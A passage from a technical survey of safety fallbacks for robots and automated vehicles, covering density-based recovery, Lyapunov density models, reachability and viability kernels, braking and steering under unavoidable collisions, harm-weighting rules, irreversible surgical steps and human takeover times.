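In another task, the robot had to put the tip of its gripper into the cylinder and push the cylinder to the target. The success rate rose only from 20% to 25%. Reichlin and colleagues don't report the number of trials, but in 20 trials this would be one extra success. The gain may have been small because the density depends on the first image and the state of the gripper. In the pick-and-drop task, the gripper closes when it picks up the cylinder, so the gripper's state indicates that the next stage has begun. In the pushing task, the gripper stays closed throughout, and the cylinder moves away from its position in the first image.

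### Checking that the system can stay in familiar states

A system that moves to a high-density state may still be unable to stay in dense regions afterwards. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by combining a density model with a *Lyapunov function*, a tool from control theory. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that must not rise as the system moves, and engineers use it to prove that the system stays near a target.

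Let P(s, a) be the density of taking action a in state s, so that −log P measures how unfamiliar this is. Kang and colleagues define

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of the max over time of −log P(sₜ, aₜ).

G is therefore the greatest unfamiliarity the system must pass through, even if it takes the best possible actions from then on.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend. Accelerating has an unfamiliarity of 1, because drivers often accelerate on a straight, but at the resulting speed every way round the bend has an unfamiliarity of at least 6. Easing off has an unfamiliarity of 2, both now and throughout the bend. A limit of 3 on the current unfamiliarity would allow both actions. The same limit on G would rule out accelerating, because its G is 6.

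Training repeatedly replaces G(s, a) with the larger of −log P(s, a) and the lowest G available at the next step. The latent safety filters described earlier use almost the same calculation, but with predicted failure in place of unfamiliarity.

Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon there is a dataset in which the trap lies just beyond it. They also show that the size of the region in which a system can remain in familiar states depends on how the data were collected. For a system that spirals outwards when left alone, this region is small if the data come from random actions, but it covers most of the dense region if they come from a controller that stabilises the system.

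The guarantee applies only to a system that starts inside the permitted set. It helps keep the system there but does not ensure that it will return if a disturbance pushes it out. Approximation errors in the learned G also weaken the guarantee. All the experiments were simulations, including a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. With a loose limit the hopper fell over, and with a very strict one it stayed in familiar states by standing still, so it did not complete the task. Kang and colleagues could not measure directly whether a run had left the range of the data, so their tests, which counted failures such as falls, can't show how often a familiar state is dangerous.

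Control theory also has *density functions*, which are not learned from data. Anders Rantzer introduced them in 2001 to prove that a system reaches its target from almost every starting point. If the state x moves with velocity f(x), a density function ρ must be positive away from the target, satisfy ∇·(ρf) > 0 almost everywhere, and meet a technical condition on its size far from the target. One can picture ρ as the density of a substance that appears everywhere and flows along the system's paths. For that density to stay constant, the substance must drain away at the target. In one dimension, with f(x) = −x and ρ(x) = 1/x², the product ρf is −1/x and its derivative 1/x² is positive, as required. Unlike the ρ in *Back to the Manifold*, which describes where demonstrators have been, Rantzer's ρ describes where trajectories flow.

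### Moving the object back instead of the robot

Returning the gripper to a familiar position doesn't help if the object is in an unfamiliar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) therefore fit a density to the positions of points on the object. When the density falls below a threshold, the robot moves the object towards positions that were common in the demonstrations, and then the cloned policy takes over.

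A second learned policy converts the desired movement of the object into robot actions. Gao and colleagues train it on the same demonstrations but express every movement relative to the object's starting position. A grasp demonstrated on the right side of a table can then also work on the left.

They also found that the plain gradient is too weak far from the data. They keep its direction but make the step size decrease as the gradient grows, so the object moves faster when it is far away. This rule also gives large steps very close to a peak, where the gradient vanishes too, so the method relies on the threshold to end the recovery before the object gets that close.

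In a simulated task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target after training on 100 demonstrations that all started on the left. From 30 starting positions on the right, recovery raised the success rate from 10% to 93%. When a physical robot had to pick up a bottle and put it on a plate, recovery raised the success rate in the unfamiliar area from 0% to 70%. This was higher than the cloned policy's 60% in the familiar area, perhaps because recovery moves the bottle to where demonstrations were densest. Gao and colleagues do not give the number of trials with the bottle.

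They also recorded recoveries in two simulated tasks and trained the cloned policy on them. The policy then succeeded in 76% to 80% of unfamiliar starts without a separate recovery policy, and did no worse on familiar ones. Recovery can therefore fill gaps in the training data, provided that the first attempts do no harm.

The method needs a model of each object and an accurate estimate of its position and orientation. It does not work for objects that bend or stretch, which excludes most of what a surgical robot handles.

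### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) adjusts a cloned policy's actions when the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts with a random action and refines it in many small steps. The system measures unfamiliarity as the squared distance between the features of the current image and those of the nearest demonstrated image. If this distance exceeds a threshold, a second network predicts the future features that the action would produce. During the last few refinement steps, the system adjusts the action to bring those features closer to the demonstrations.

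The gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so it doesn't fade as a plain density gradient does. But the prediction becomes less reliable as the distance increases. Sun and Song acknowledge that their system corrects only short, local deviations.

They tested it on a physical robot that had to fit a belt around two pulleys, varying the position of the board and the robot's starting pose. Over 40 runs, the success rate rose from 55% to 75%. In another test, the robot had to handle a cup and a saucer, but its wrist camera could see neither. Under the cloned policy, the robot kept moving the wrong way until it reached a joint limit. With the correction, it tilted its camera down, found the objects and finished the task.

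To train the prediction network, Sun and Song let the robot make mistakes. In simulation, they ran half-trained versions of the policy and recorded both successes and failures. For the belt, they recorded 400 runs from random starting positions. Nobody could collect such data on a patient or in traffic, so a surgical or road version would need data from simulation, artificial tissue or a test track.

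The training data also have to cover the states that the fallback creates. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a robot that dodges people and then has to resume its task from wherever it ends up. In 80 trials, the policy succeeded 20 times alone and 51 times with Latent Policy Barrier. Training the prediction network on recordings of dodging and resuming raised the number of successes to 73.

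### Retracing steps and starting again

A robot can also return to familiar states by retracing its path. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, tested this on a four-legged robot that steers by camera. When the view becomes unfamiliar, a heat map shows which part of the image is responsible. If that part is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise, it replays its recent commands in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

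In one test, obstacles suddenly appeared close to the robot 20 times. The robot detected 18 of them and recovered from 17 of those. A version that chose its recovery actions at random recovered from 11 of 18. Knowing where the problem is therefore seems to help even when the available actions are very simple.

Retracing keeps the robot on ground it has just crossed, so its path is less likely to run through an obstacle than one that follows a density gradient. But the robot may slip or someone may step into its path, so reversing the commands does not guarantee a clear route. Withdrawing a guidewire is similar and carries similar risks. A car can rarely retrace its path on a motorway.

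Another option is to restart the task from a known pose. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) gave a robot three responses to an anomaly, to be tried in order: pausing for a few seconds, shifting its arm by about 2 cm, and moving to a starting pose similar to ones from which it has succeeded before.

The robot had to reach a door handle while the experimenters blocked its view or disturbed its path. It failed in all 20 trials without these responses and succeeded in 15 of 20 (75%) with them. Pausing worked in three of 48 attempts, shifting in three of 45 and resetting in nine of 42. The robot always tried resetting last, which gave temporary obstructions more time to disappear, so the counts may exaggerate the advantage of resetting. In some of the remaining trials, the robot collided with the handle because the monitor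 had failed to detect the problem.

In a second task, the robot had to put an object into a bowl. With disturbances, the success rate rose from 48% to 60% (from 12 to 15 of 25 trials). The policy succeeded only 56% of the time without disturbances, so it had little room to improve.

The reset method also uses a density model, fitted to successful starting poses, but only to choose a destination. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, and an ordinary path planner can choose a route that avoids known obstacles. For a robot that has not yet touched anything, this is simpler than following a gradient and probably safer. Resetting can't undo what the robot has done to an object, and a surgical robot halfway through a cut has no starting pose to return to.

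### Whether familiar states are safe

All the density methods treat familiar states as good ones. The way back to a familiar state can be unsafe, even though the demonstrators visited that state without disaster. Suppose a knock leaves a surgical grasper on the far side of a loop of bowel, 4 cm from its usual path. The gradient may point through the bowel, because the density model has no information about what lies between the grasper and the path. The model also describes only the position of the tip, while the rigid shaft behind it can press on other tissue. A planner needs to check the whole route, and a limit on force should stop the arm if the check is wrong.

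Demonstrations can also pass close to a hazard. Suppose surgeons follow a line 2 mm to the right of a nerve, and the fitted bell curve has a spread of 1 mm. The density at the nerve is then 14% of its peak, while at a harmless point 5 mm to the right of the line it is less than 0.0004%. The nerve therefore counts as about 36,000 times more familiar than the harmless point. Following the gradient would move the instrument from safe tissue to within 2 mm of the nerve, where a small overshoot would damage the nerve.

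Careful surgery may make this worse, because a density fitted to video frames reflects how long the instrument spent in each place. If surgeons slow down beside a delicate structure, more frames come from there, and the density there is higher.

In *Back to the Manifold*, the density depends on the first image of the run, so it doesn't change if an assistant later places a clamp across the usual path. The recovery policy may then drive the gripper into the clamp. Gao and colleagues' method measures the object's position at every step, so it can follow an object that has moved, but it doesn't check for new obstacles either.

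The most serious problem is a wrong state estimate. Suppose the gripper is on its usual path, but the encoder's estimate is 5 cm too far to the right. The recovery policy moves the gripper 5 cm to the left, until the estimate is back at the centre of the data. The density is now at its peak, so the cloned policy takes over again with the gripper 5 cm off its path. The recovery caused this error, and the density score can't reveal it because it is calculated from the wrong estimate.

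Such errors are likely when the image is unfamiliar. Reichlin and colleagues trained their encoder in one scene with a fixed camera, so it may output almost anything for an image full of smoke. Their method can bring a robot back from an unfamiliar position that is clearly visible in the image, but it should not run when the image itself is unfamiliar. A separate monitor has to detect that case and select a fallback that doesn't need the encoder. In a surgical robot, joint sensors can also measure the gripper's position, and a mismatch with the encoder's output is a good reason not to follow the gradient.

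A robot can learn about danger more directly from examples of it. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a violation, such as a collision, giving less weight to later violations. If the estimate exceeds a limit, a recovery policy chooses an action with a lower estimate. A nerve beside the usual path would count as dangerous even if the demonstrations passed close to it, as long as the training data included contact with it.

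In one test, a research version of the da Vinci robot used this method to try to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three training runs, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method tested. In most of the tasks studied, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The robot had detected the danger but failed to avoid it, so asking a person for help at that point might have worked better. The method also needs recorded violations, and although engineers can collect these by letting a robot hit plastic blocks, they can't let it injure patients' nerves to do so.

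### The nearest surgical evidence

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) tested a return to familiar states on a da Vinci robot. The robot had to follow a red line on gauze shaken by a moving platform. An overhead camera measured the position of the robot's tip and its distance from the line.

Lee and colleagues fit a boundary around the demonstrated states, using a function g that is positive inside the boundary, zero on it and negative outside. If the cloned policy's next movement is large enough to risk crossing the boundary, the recovery policy takes over. It has no model of how its commands change the state, so it makes a very small random movement and checks g. The robot then takes a larger step in the same direction if g rose, or in the opposite direction if it didn't. The steps shrink near the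 boundary, so a robot that can't recover comes to a halt.

| Outcome | Cloned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 24% | 52% |
| Halted | 0% | 36% |
| "Collided" | 76% | 12% |

In this test, a "collision" meant that the tip strayed more than 4 mm from the line, so the robot did not necessarily hit anything. Lee and colleagues do not state the number of test runs. They also put the cloned policy at a disadvantage, because the demonstrations never deviated from the line and so gave it no examples of correcting an error. Of the 64-percentage-point reduction in collisions, 36 points came from runs that halted instead and 28 from runs that finished.

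Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never violates a constraint, but they assume that all the familiar states inside the boundary are safe. They also assume that a small command changes the state only slightly, so a zero command would not change it at all. This isn't true on a moving platform or in a breathing patient. The proof also treats the boundary as constant between steps, although the method fits a separate one for each time step. The da Vinci result is therefore experimental evidence that the method can help, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover it.

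In a simulated pushing task, recovery cut collisions by 83%, but the robot completed only 65% as many runs as it did with the cloned policy alone, and an average run took 1.5 seconds instead of 0.13. If a surgical instrument were touching tissue, even small random test movements would need a strict force limit.

### The evidence from road vehicles

There appears to be no published test of density-gradient recovery on a road vehicle. The method fits a car badly because it relies on the equation E(s′) = E(s) + a, which doesn't hold for steering and braking commands. A gripper can move in any direction, but a car can't move sideways, and the effect of turning the wheel depends on the car's speed and heading.

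A density gradient could also undo a successful fallback. The speed of a car stopped on the hard shoulder is 15 standard deviations below the average in the earlier motorway recordings, so the log-density gradient would push the car strongly towards 30 m/s and back into traffic.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) instead defines the target states as those from which a given driving policy stays safe by itself, however rare they were in the training data. If an event such as another car running a red light pushes the vehicle out of this set, the method changes the policy's outputs to bring the vehicle back safely in a finite time. It does not change the outputs while the vehicle is inside the set.

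*Race to Recovery* (2026) steers a sliding car back to a physical target, the stable sideways slip and rate of turn of ordinary driving, while limiting its steering and how far it strays from its path. *AutoAgent0* (2026) generates recovery manoeuvres from the local geometry and checks them against explicit rules, so the manoeuvres do not depend on the driving policy's training data. A vision-language model only selects the type of manoeuvre.

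The closest evidence from driving with cloned policies is an observation in a simulator. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a cloned policy sometimes left its lane or the road, steered back and continued, although its training data contained no demonstrated recoveries. The training recordings began with random offsets of up to 25 cm and 3°, but the policy recovered from much larger deviations. The author does not claim to have found a recovery mechanism, and proposes testing recovery by starting the car at a range of measured offsets and counting how often it returns to the lane within five seconds.

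## Acting when no safe return path exists

Recovery policies and stored stops both depend on a safe way back, which does not always exist. A child may run into the road 10 m ahead of a car that needs 25 m to stop, or a surgical robot may lose its camera image with an artery half cut. The fallback then has to choose among actions that all do some harm.

### Inevitable collision states and viability kernels

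An *inevitable collision state* is one from which a machine will eventually hit something whatever it does next. The paper that introduced the concept, *Inevitable collision states*, accounts for moving obstacles, so a car on a clear stretch of road can be in such a state if a lorry is about to cross its path. For a surgical robot, the equivalent is a state from which every action injures the patient.

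LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), gives the example of a vehicle travelling towards a large wall at 100 km/h from 2 m away. It has not yet crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The region of such states grows with the square of the speed. For a car that can only brake, at 8 m/s², it extends about 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s and 25 m at 20 m/s. LaValle distinguishes this from being trapped. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley is trapped, but it can avoid a collision by staying still.

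The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls it the largest safe set. The kernel is usually larger than the invariant set of a particular fallback, because that fallback may not use every available action. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot brake in time to avoid a stationary van 20 m ahead, but it may still be inside the kernel if it can steer into a clear lane.

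Staying safe for ever is hard in traffic. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts the idea to moving obstacles and achieves safety without a time limit in only two special cases. The basic difficulty, described in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), is that another road user can swerve so abruptly that every path open to the car ends in a collision. A car that avoided every state in which this could happen could hardly drive next to other traffic.

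### Computing the sets backwards

Engineers compute these sets by working backwards from the failures, as in the study of the taxiing aircraft. In a small example, a car is d squares from a wall and moves s squares per step. At each step it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves. It crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of squares left.

On the first pass, the computer removes every state from which all three choices crash immediately. For example, it removes the state with no squares left and a speed of 2, because even slowing to 1 hits the wall. On the second pass, it removes states from which every choice leads to a crash or to a state already removed. With two squares left and a speed of 3, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2, which puts it in the state removed on the first pass. With three squares left at the same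 speed, it can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop at the wall. The computer repeats the passes until nothing changes, and the remaining states form the kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses this kind of trimming on pairs of states and actions.

For continuous motion, the usual method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which replaces the yes-or-no label with a safety value at each point of a grid. It often assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as wind or another driver's actions. A state in the resulting danger set may therefore still be recoverable. If a pedestrian steps back instead of forward, the car may still miss them, so the fallback should keep trying to escape.

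Computing time and memory use rise steeply with the number of quantities in the state. Weekly and Bayen (2026) describe a fast solver for graphics processors in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. With 51 grid points per quantity, it took 9 milliseconds for a problem with three quantities and 220 milliseconds for one with four. At the same speed per grid point, six quantities would take nearly ten minutes, and a single copy of the grid would need about 70 gigabytes of memory, while their card has 20. The position, heading and speed of one car make four quantities. Adding three other cars brings the total to 16, and the grid would have about 2 × 10²⁷ points.

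This limits a robot's ability to recompute its danger set while it operates. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, write that it is impractical for a deployed robot to solve the problem again whenever the obstacles change. Weekly and Bayen's timings show that this is now practical, but only for small problems. On a coarser grid with 31 points per quantity, an onboard computer solved a four-quantity problem in 54 milliseconds.

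Neural networks can handle much larger problems by learning the safety value instead of storing it on a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested their network on problems with up to 80 quantities and on a physical model racing car. However, a network can label a state safe when failure is already unavoidable. *ConDR* (2026) explains that this kind of error hides danger, while the opposite error only makes the machine too cautious. Feng and colleagues penalise the dangerous kind more heavily during training, which makes it rarer but does not rule it out. A kernel computed on a finite grid may also include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025).

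A machine may therefore enter an inevitable collision state without warning from its safety software, so its designers need to decide in advance what it should do there.

### Braking and steering when a crash is close

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a stationary obstacle appears 20 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so braking can't prevent the crash. The impact speed after braking over a distance d is

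√(v² − 2ad) = √(400 − 320) ≈ 8.9 m/s.

If the system takes half a second to react, the car covers 10 m at full speed and has only 10 m left for braking. It then hits the obstacle at √(400 − 160) ≈ 15.5 m/s. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so braking after the delay removes 40% of it, compared with 80% for immediate braking.

Whether a plan avoids a collision is now the wrong measure, because both cars crash, but one crash has three times the energy of the other. A controller that checks only for collisions would reject both plans as equally bad. It might then fail to brake at all, or waste the half second searching for a collision-free plan that does not exist.

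Braking gently would be just as bad. Under the EU rules, a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should normally aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, even a car that reacts immediately hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s. The rules treat an imminent collision separately, as an "emergency operation", and the fallback needs to make the same distinction.

Steering may avoid the crash. If the car has to move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s², the move takes 0.71 s, or 14 m of road at 20 m/s. The distance needed for steering grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car can also brake at 8 m/s², steering needs less road than braking above about 11 m/s (41 km/h).

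The car can also brake and steer at the same time, but both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide at most 8 m/s² of acceleration, braking at 6.4 m/s² leaves 4.8 m/s² for steering, because 6.4² + 4.8² = 8².

| Response | Immediate | After a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | Hits at 8.9 m/s | Hits at 15.5 m/s |
| Steering only | Clears the obstacle at 20 m/s | Hits at 20 m/s, 1 m off-centre |
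| Braking and steering | Clears the obstacle at 12 m/s | Hits at 16.5 m/s, 0.7 m off-centre |

Half a second of delay changes which response is right as well as how bad the crash is. If the car reacts at once and has room beside it, braking while swerving is best because the car misses the obstacle and slows down. After the delay, the car will crash anyway, so it should brake in a straight line. This gives the slowest impact and spreads it across the whole front of the car, which crumple zones handle best.

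These figures make steering look more effective than it is. Tyres need time to build up sideways force, and a car that has just moved 2 m sideways is still moving sideways at nearly 6 m/s. It needs about another 2 m to straighten up, so it moves sideways by more than the width of a typical lane in total. If a cyclist is in that space, the car avoids the first collision but hits the cyclist.

The controller usually has only probabilities to work with. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (2024) compares a path with a 40% chance of a collision of 10% severity to one with a 30% chance of a collision of 20% severity. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected severity of 4% for the first path and 6% for the second, so the first does less harm on average even though a collision is more likely. This result depends on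 the severity scale, and someone has to decide how that scale weighs injuries such as broken legs against deaths.

### Weighing harm between people

The scale also has to cover harm to different people. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles puts protecting human life first. If a risk to life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It must not put occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. It should also consider how vulnerable the road users involved are.

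Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported to the transport ministry in 2017, ruled out distinguishing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it, and that nobody can fully standardise a real choice between one life and another.

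Public opinion does not match these rulings. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million answers to online dilemmas. Respondents tended to prefer saving more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A car that favoured the young would break both the German commission's rule and the EU's. Survey answers are also weak grounds for a safety rule because respondents knew everyone's age and the outcome of each choice, which a car with a second left cannot determine with any certainty.

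The more practical disagreement is about how to add up risks. Suppose one manoeuvre gives each of three people a 10% risk of serious injury, and another gives a single person a 25% risk. The expected number of injuries is 0.3 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so a designer who minimises total harm picks the second, while one who wants to limit the greatest risk to any one person picks the first. The EU rules quoted above do not settle this. The German commission accepts programming that reduces injuries, which favours the second manoeuvre, but if the single person is a bystander on the pavement, the commission's rule about uninvolved people counts against that choice.

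The rule on vulnerability can also conflict with the rule on personal characteristics. A pedestrian is more vulnerable than someone in a car, and a designer can account for this without knowing anything about the person. A frail person of 85 is also more vulnerable than a healthy one of 30, but giving them more weight for that reason would mean using their age and health, which are personal characteristics. The safest reading is that designers should consider how each person is travelling and how hard the impact would be, but not who they are.

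Choices about how to divide risk matter more in ordinary driving than in rare dilemmas. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist can move 20 cm towards the lorry, which adds a little risk for its passengers and removes some for the cyclist. It makes thousands of these choices for every emergency. UN News reported that the new UN rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. That sets a standard for total risk, but two systems could both meet it and divide the risk quite differently.

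### Surgical steps that cannot be undone

Nearly all the harm in an operation falls on one patient, so a surgical robot has to compare possible injuries to that patient rather than weigh people against each other. The step in progress may already have made it impossible to go back. *Physical AI* notes that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. In surgery, a successful cut can do this too, since no later movement restores the uncut vessel.

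Suppose a robot is dividing an artery when its camera fails, with the jaws of one instrument pressing on the cut. In this example, which uses invented figures, a surgeon needs five minutes to gain direct access. If the robot keeps the jaws closed, the artery leaks 10 ml a minute and the patient loses 50 ml of blood. If it opens the jaws and withdraws, the artery bleeds at 100 ml a minute and the patient loses 500 ml. The robot could also finish the step by placing a clip, which takes ten seconds. If the clip works, the patient loses about 2 ml. If it tears the artery, bleeding rises to 300 ml a minute and the patient loses 1,500 ml.

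If p is the chance of a tear, finishing is better than holding when

2(1 − p) + 1,500p < 50,

which means p below about 3%. With a clear view, the chance might be 1%, and the robot should place the clip. Without a view it might be 20%, and the robot should hold. Withdrawing is the worst of the three unless the chance of a tear is above about a third.

When a curved needle is partway through the bowel wall, freezing it or pulling it straight back would tear the hole. Completing the rotation may cause the least damage if only a few millimetres of the needle's curve remain and the tip was clear of other tissue in the last good image. If the needle has barely entered, rotating it back along its own path is better.

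A surgical robot may have no good state to wait in when a graft is only half attached. Suppose the robot is sewing a replacement section into an artery and has placed six of twelve stitches. Surgeons have clamped the artery, which cuts off blood to the tissue beyond it. Opening the clamps would cause heavy bleeding through the gap, but keeping them closed slowly kills the tissue. The car in the alley is only trapped, in LaValle's terms, whereas here staying still also does harm. The robot can hold for some minutes, but in that time somebody has to finish the join or provide another route for the blood.

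A robot that has lost its view can choose well among these options only if its software tracks which step it was performing and how far it had got. Recording the robot's own commands is a more dependable way to do this than using a video classifier like the one Yee and colleagues tried. The robot also needs force readings that don't depend on the camera, and a jaw controller that can hold a steady force without an image.

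The last camera image goes out of date quickly. In the earlier needle example, tissue moving with the patient's breathing reaches a top speed of about 6 mm a second, so a fifth of a second after the camera fails, the target may be more than 1 mm from its last known position. Finishing without the camera is therefore more reasonable when the instrument already holds the tissue and moves with it than when it still has to reach the target.

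Current methods cannot compute a viability kernel for an irreversible surgical cut. *VBOC* (2023) learns the boundary of the kernel for a robot arm, but it cannot handle contact with a perfectly rigid surface, because the forces change abruptly. Forces change less abruptly in contact with soft tissue, but modelling the tissue would add many more quantities to the state, few of which are known for a particular patient. The practical alternative is to allow the cut only after software or staff have confirmed that the clip is loaded, a second camera works and a surgeon is ready.

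### Three reasons for having no way out

A machine may have no usable escape because none exists, because it can't find one in time, or because it can't confirm that one is safe. These causes need different remedies, even though the resulting crash may look the same.

When no safe path physically exists, better software can by then only reduce the harm. The car should brake as hard as the situation allows, sound its horn and tighten the seat belts. Earlier measures help more, such as lower speeds, longer planning horizons, or better tyres and brakes. If the car in the example had been travelling at 17.9 m/s instead of 20 m/s and had braked at once, it would have stopped within the 20 m.

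When a safe return path exists but the system can't find it in time, the system needs a faster way to decide, such as a stored stopping manoeuvre or a simple backup controller. More computing power helps only if it shortens the delay.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edited recorded road scenes to put a pedestrian or stationary car in the vehicle's path, then compared each learned driving model's planned path with its plan for the original scene. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and would have reached the object in 0.5 to 2 seconds. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 40 km/h stops in under 8 m, so a car that braked immediately at that rate could have avoided every object that was at least a second away at constant speed.

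All six models reacted weakly. Four of them lowered the average speed of the remaining collisions by less than 2 km/h. Even in the best result, from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62% of plans were unsafe. Excluding scenes where even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a crash barely changed the improvement in safety. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning, which mentioned the inserted pedestrians, but their planned movements mostly failed to avoid them.

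The test scored a single four-second plan, whereas a real car replans many times a second and may have a separate emergency brake. The result is still good evidence against relying on such a model to provide its own fallback. Once the problem had been found, it was fairly easy to fix in one of the models, ReCogDrive. A short round of extra training on edited scenes taught the model to brake hard, even for kinds of object that were not in that training.

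Faster planning does not help when a path exists but the machine can't confirm it. For example, a car may have a clear lane beside it but no working side sensor. Suppose that lane carries oncoming traffic and there is a 25% chance that a car is in the way. If two similar cars collide head-on, each travelling at 20 m/s, each stops about as violently as if it had hit a wall at that speed. If the energy of that impact counts as 1, swerving exposes the car's own occupants to an expected impact energy of 0.25, while braking but still hitting a heavy lorry at 8.9 m/s exposes them to a certain 0.2. The car should therefore brake, even before counting the people in the other car. If a working sensor reduced the 25% to 1%, the car should swerve.

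When a machine cannot tell whether the return path is clear, it can gather more information or choose an action that is tolerable either way. A second kind of sensor may detect what the first misses, and slowing down gives the machine more time to look. A surgical robot may be able to feel for a vessel with a very light touch, but only under a strict force limit.

Zheng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between three effects of a sudden event. A burst tyre changes how the vehicle can move. A parked van that hides a crossing changes which positions count as safe. A sensor fault changes what the vehicle can observe, although the road has not changed. One event can have more than one of these effects, as when heavy rain reduces both grip and visibility.

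*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a way to find the moment at which a collision became unavoidable, which can help investigators separate some of the causes of a crash. The method tests whether any steering and braking by the car could have avoided all the surrounding vehicles, given their recorded paths. If an escape existed when the obstacle first came into view, the crash was still physically avoidable at that point. The method assumes that nobody else would have reacted to the car's movements, which is reasonable for a second or two. It also assumes the car knew exactly where everyone was about to go, so it can find escapes that no real driver could have known about.

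### A fallback ladder that begins with a stop

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a fixed order of responses for a robot that has run out of acceptable actions. In normal operation, their robot generates 8 or 16 possible movements. A learned model ranks them, and a separate set of eight fixed checks rejects any that would, for example, hit a known object or leave the robot without room to stop. If the checks reject every movement, the robot goes through four steps:

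1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It backs up along its recent path to the last state in which some movement passed the checks.
3. It plans again, with more candidate movements and a shorter look ahead.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

The order suits a warehouse robot because it begins with the quickest response and calls for a person only when the robot can't solve the problem alone. But Zhong and colleagues assume that a safe stop is always available. They say this requires a cautious model of the robot's body and braking, and an accurate map of free space. They exclude unmodelled loads, blind spots and obstacles that bend or stretch. A surgical robot that has lost its view is among soft tissue it can't see, so the assumption fails when the robot needs to stop safely.

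A fallback can be available and still end in harm. A car that is 20 m from an obstacle and moving too fast to stop in that distance can still brake, but it will crash. Checking the stopping distance beforehand prevents many such crashes, but not those where the obstacle appears after the check.

Backing up does not undo what the robot has moved or cut. Planning less far ahead makes it easier for a movement to pass the checks, partly because they then cover less of the future. Planning also takes time. A normal decision took 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, and a car at 20 m/s travels about 12 m in that time. The fixed checks alone took 14 milliseconds, so a fast machine should apply them to a few stored emergency manoeuvres instead of generating new ones.

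Zhong and colleagues tested the system in 600 simulated runs of long tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Compared with the learned controller alone, the full system raised the success rate from 54% to 62% and cut collisions from 18% to 3%. With the fixed checks but no learned ranking, the collision rate was 4%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the checks. The robot used the ladder in 8% of runs and needed a person's help in 12%. The remaining collisions show that passing the checks does not guarantee safe contact. An arm above a table can nearly always stop without harm, so the simulation did not test the assumption behind the first step.

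A better first step for other machines is whichever waiting action does least harm in the current state, such as stopping for a car on an empty road or holding a steady force for a gripper on a bleeding vessel. The machine should also call for help at the start instead of the end, because a person needs time to respond and the machine can work through the other steps meanwhile. This would produce more unnecessary calls, which are a small burden in an operating theatre with a surgeon present but a serious one for a robotaxi company whose cars may all call at once.

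### How long human takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They were slower when using a hand-held device and faster when the situation was urgent. In the car example, the obstacle is one second away, so an average driver would respond well after the crash.

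Drivers' takeover times vary too widely for an average to be a good basis for a time limit, so a car needs a fallback that works when nobody responds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers probably took their time because they could, but the slowest would still have exceeded the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before the car starts its own manoeuvre.

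These studies mostly measure the time to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, but understanding the traffic takes longer. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds may steer into a car they have not noticed.

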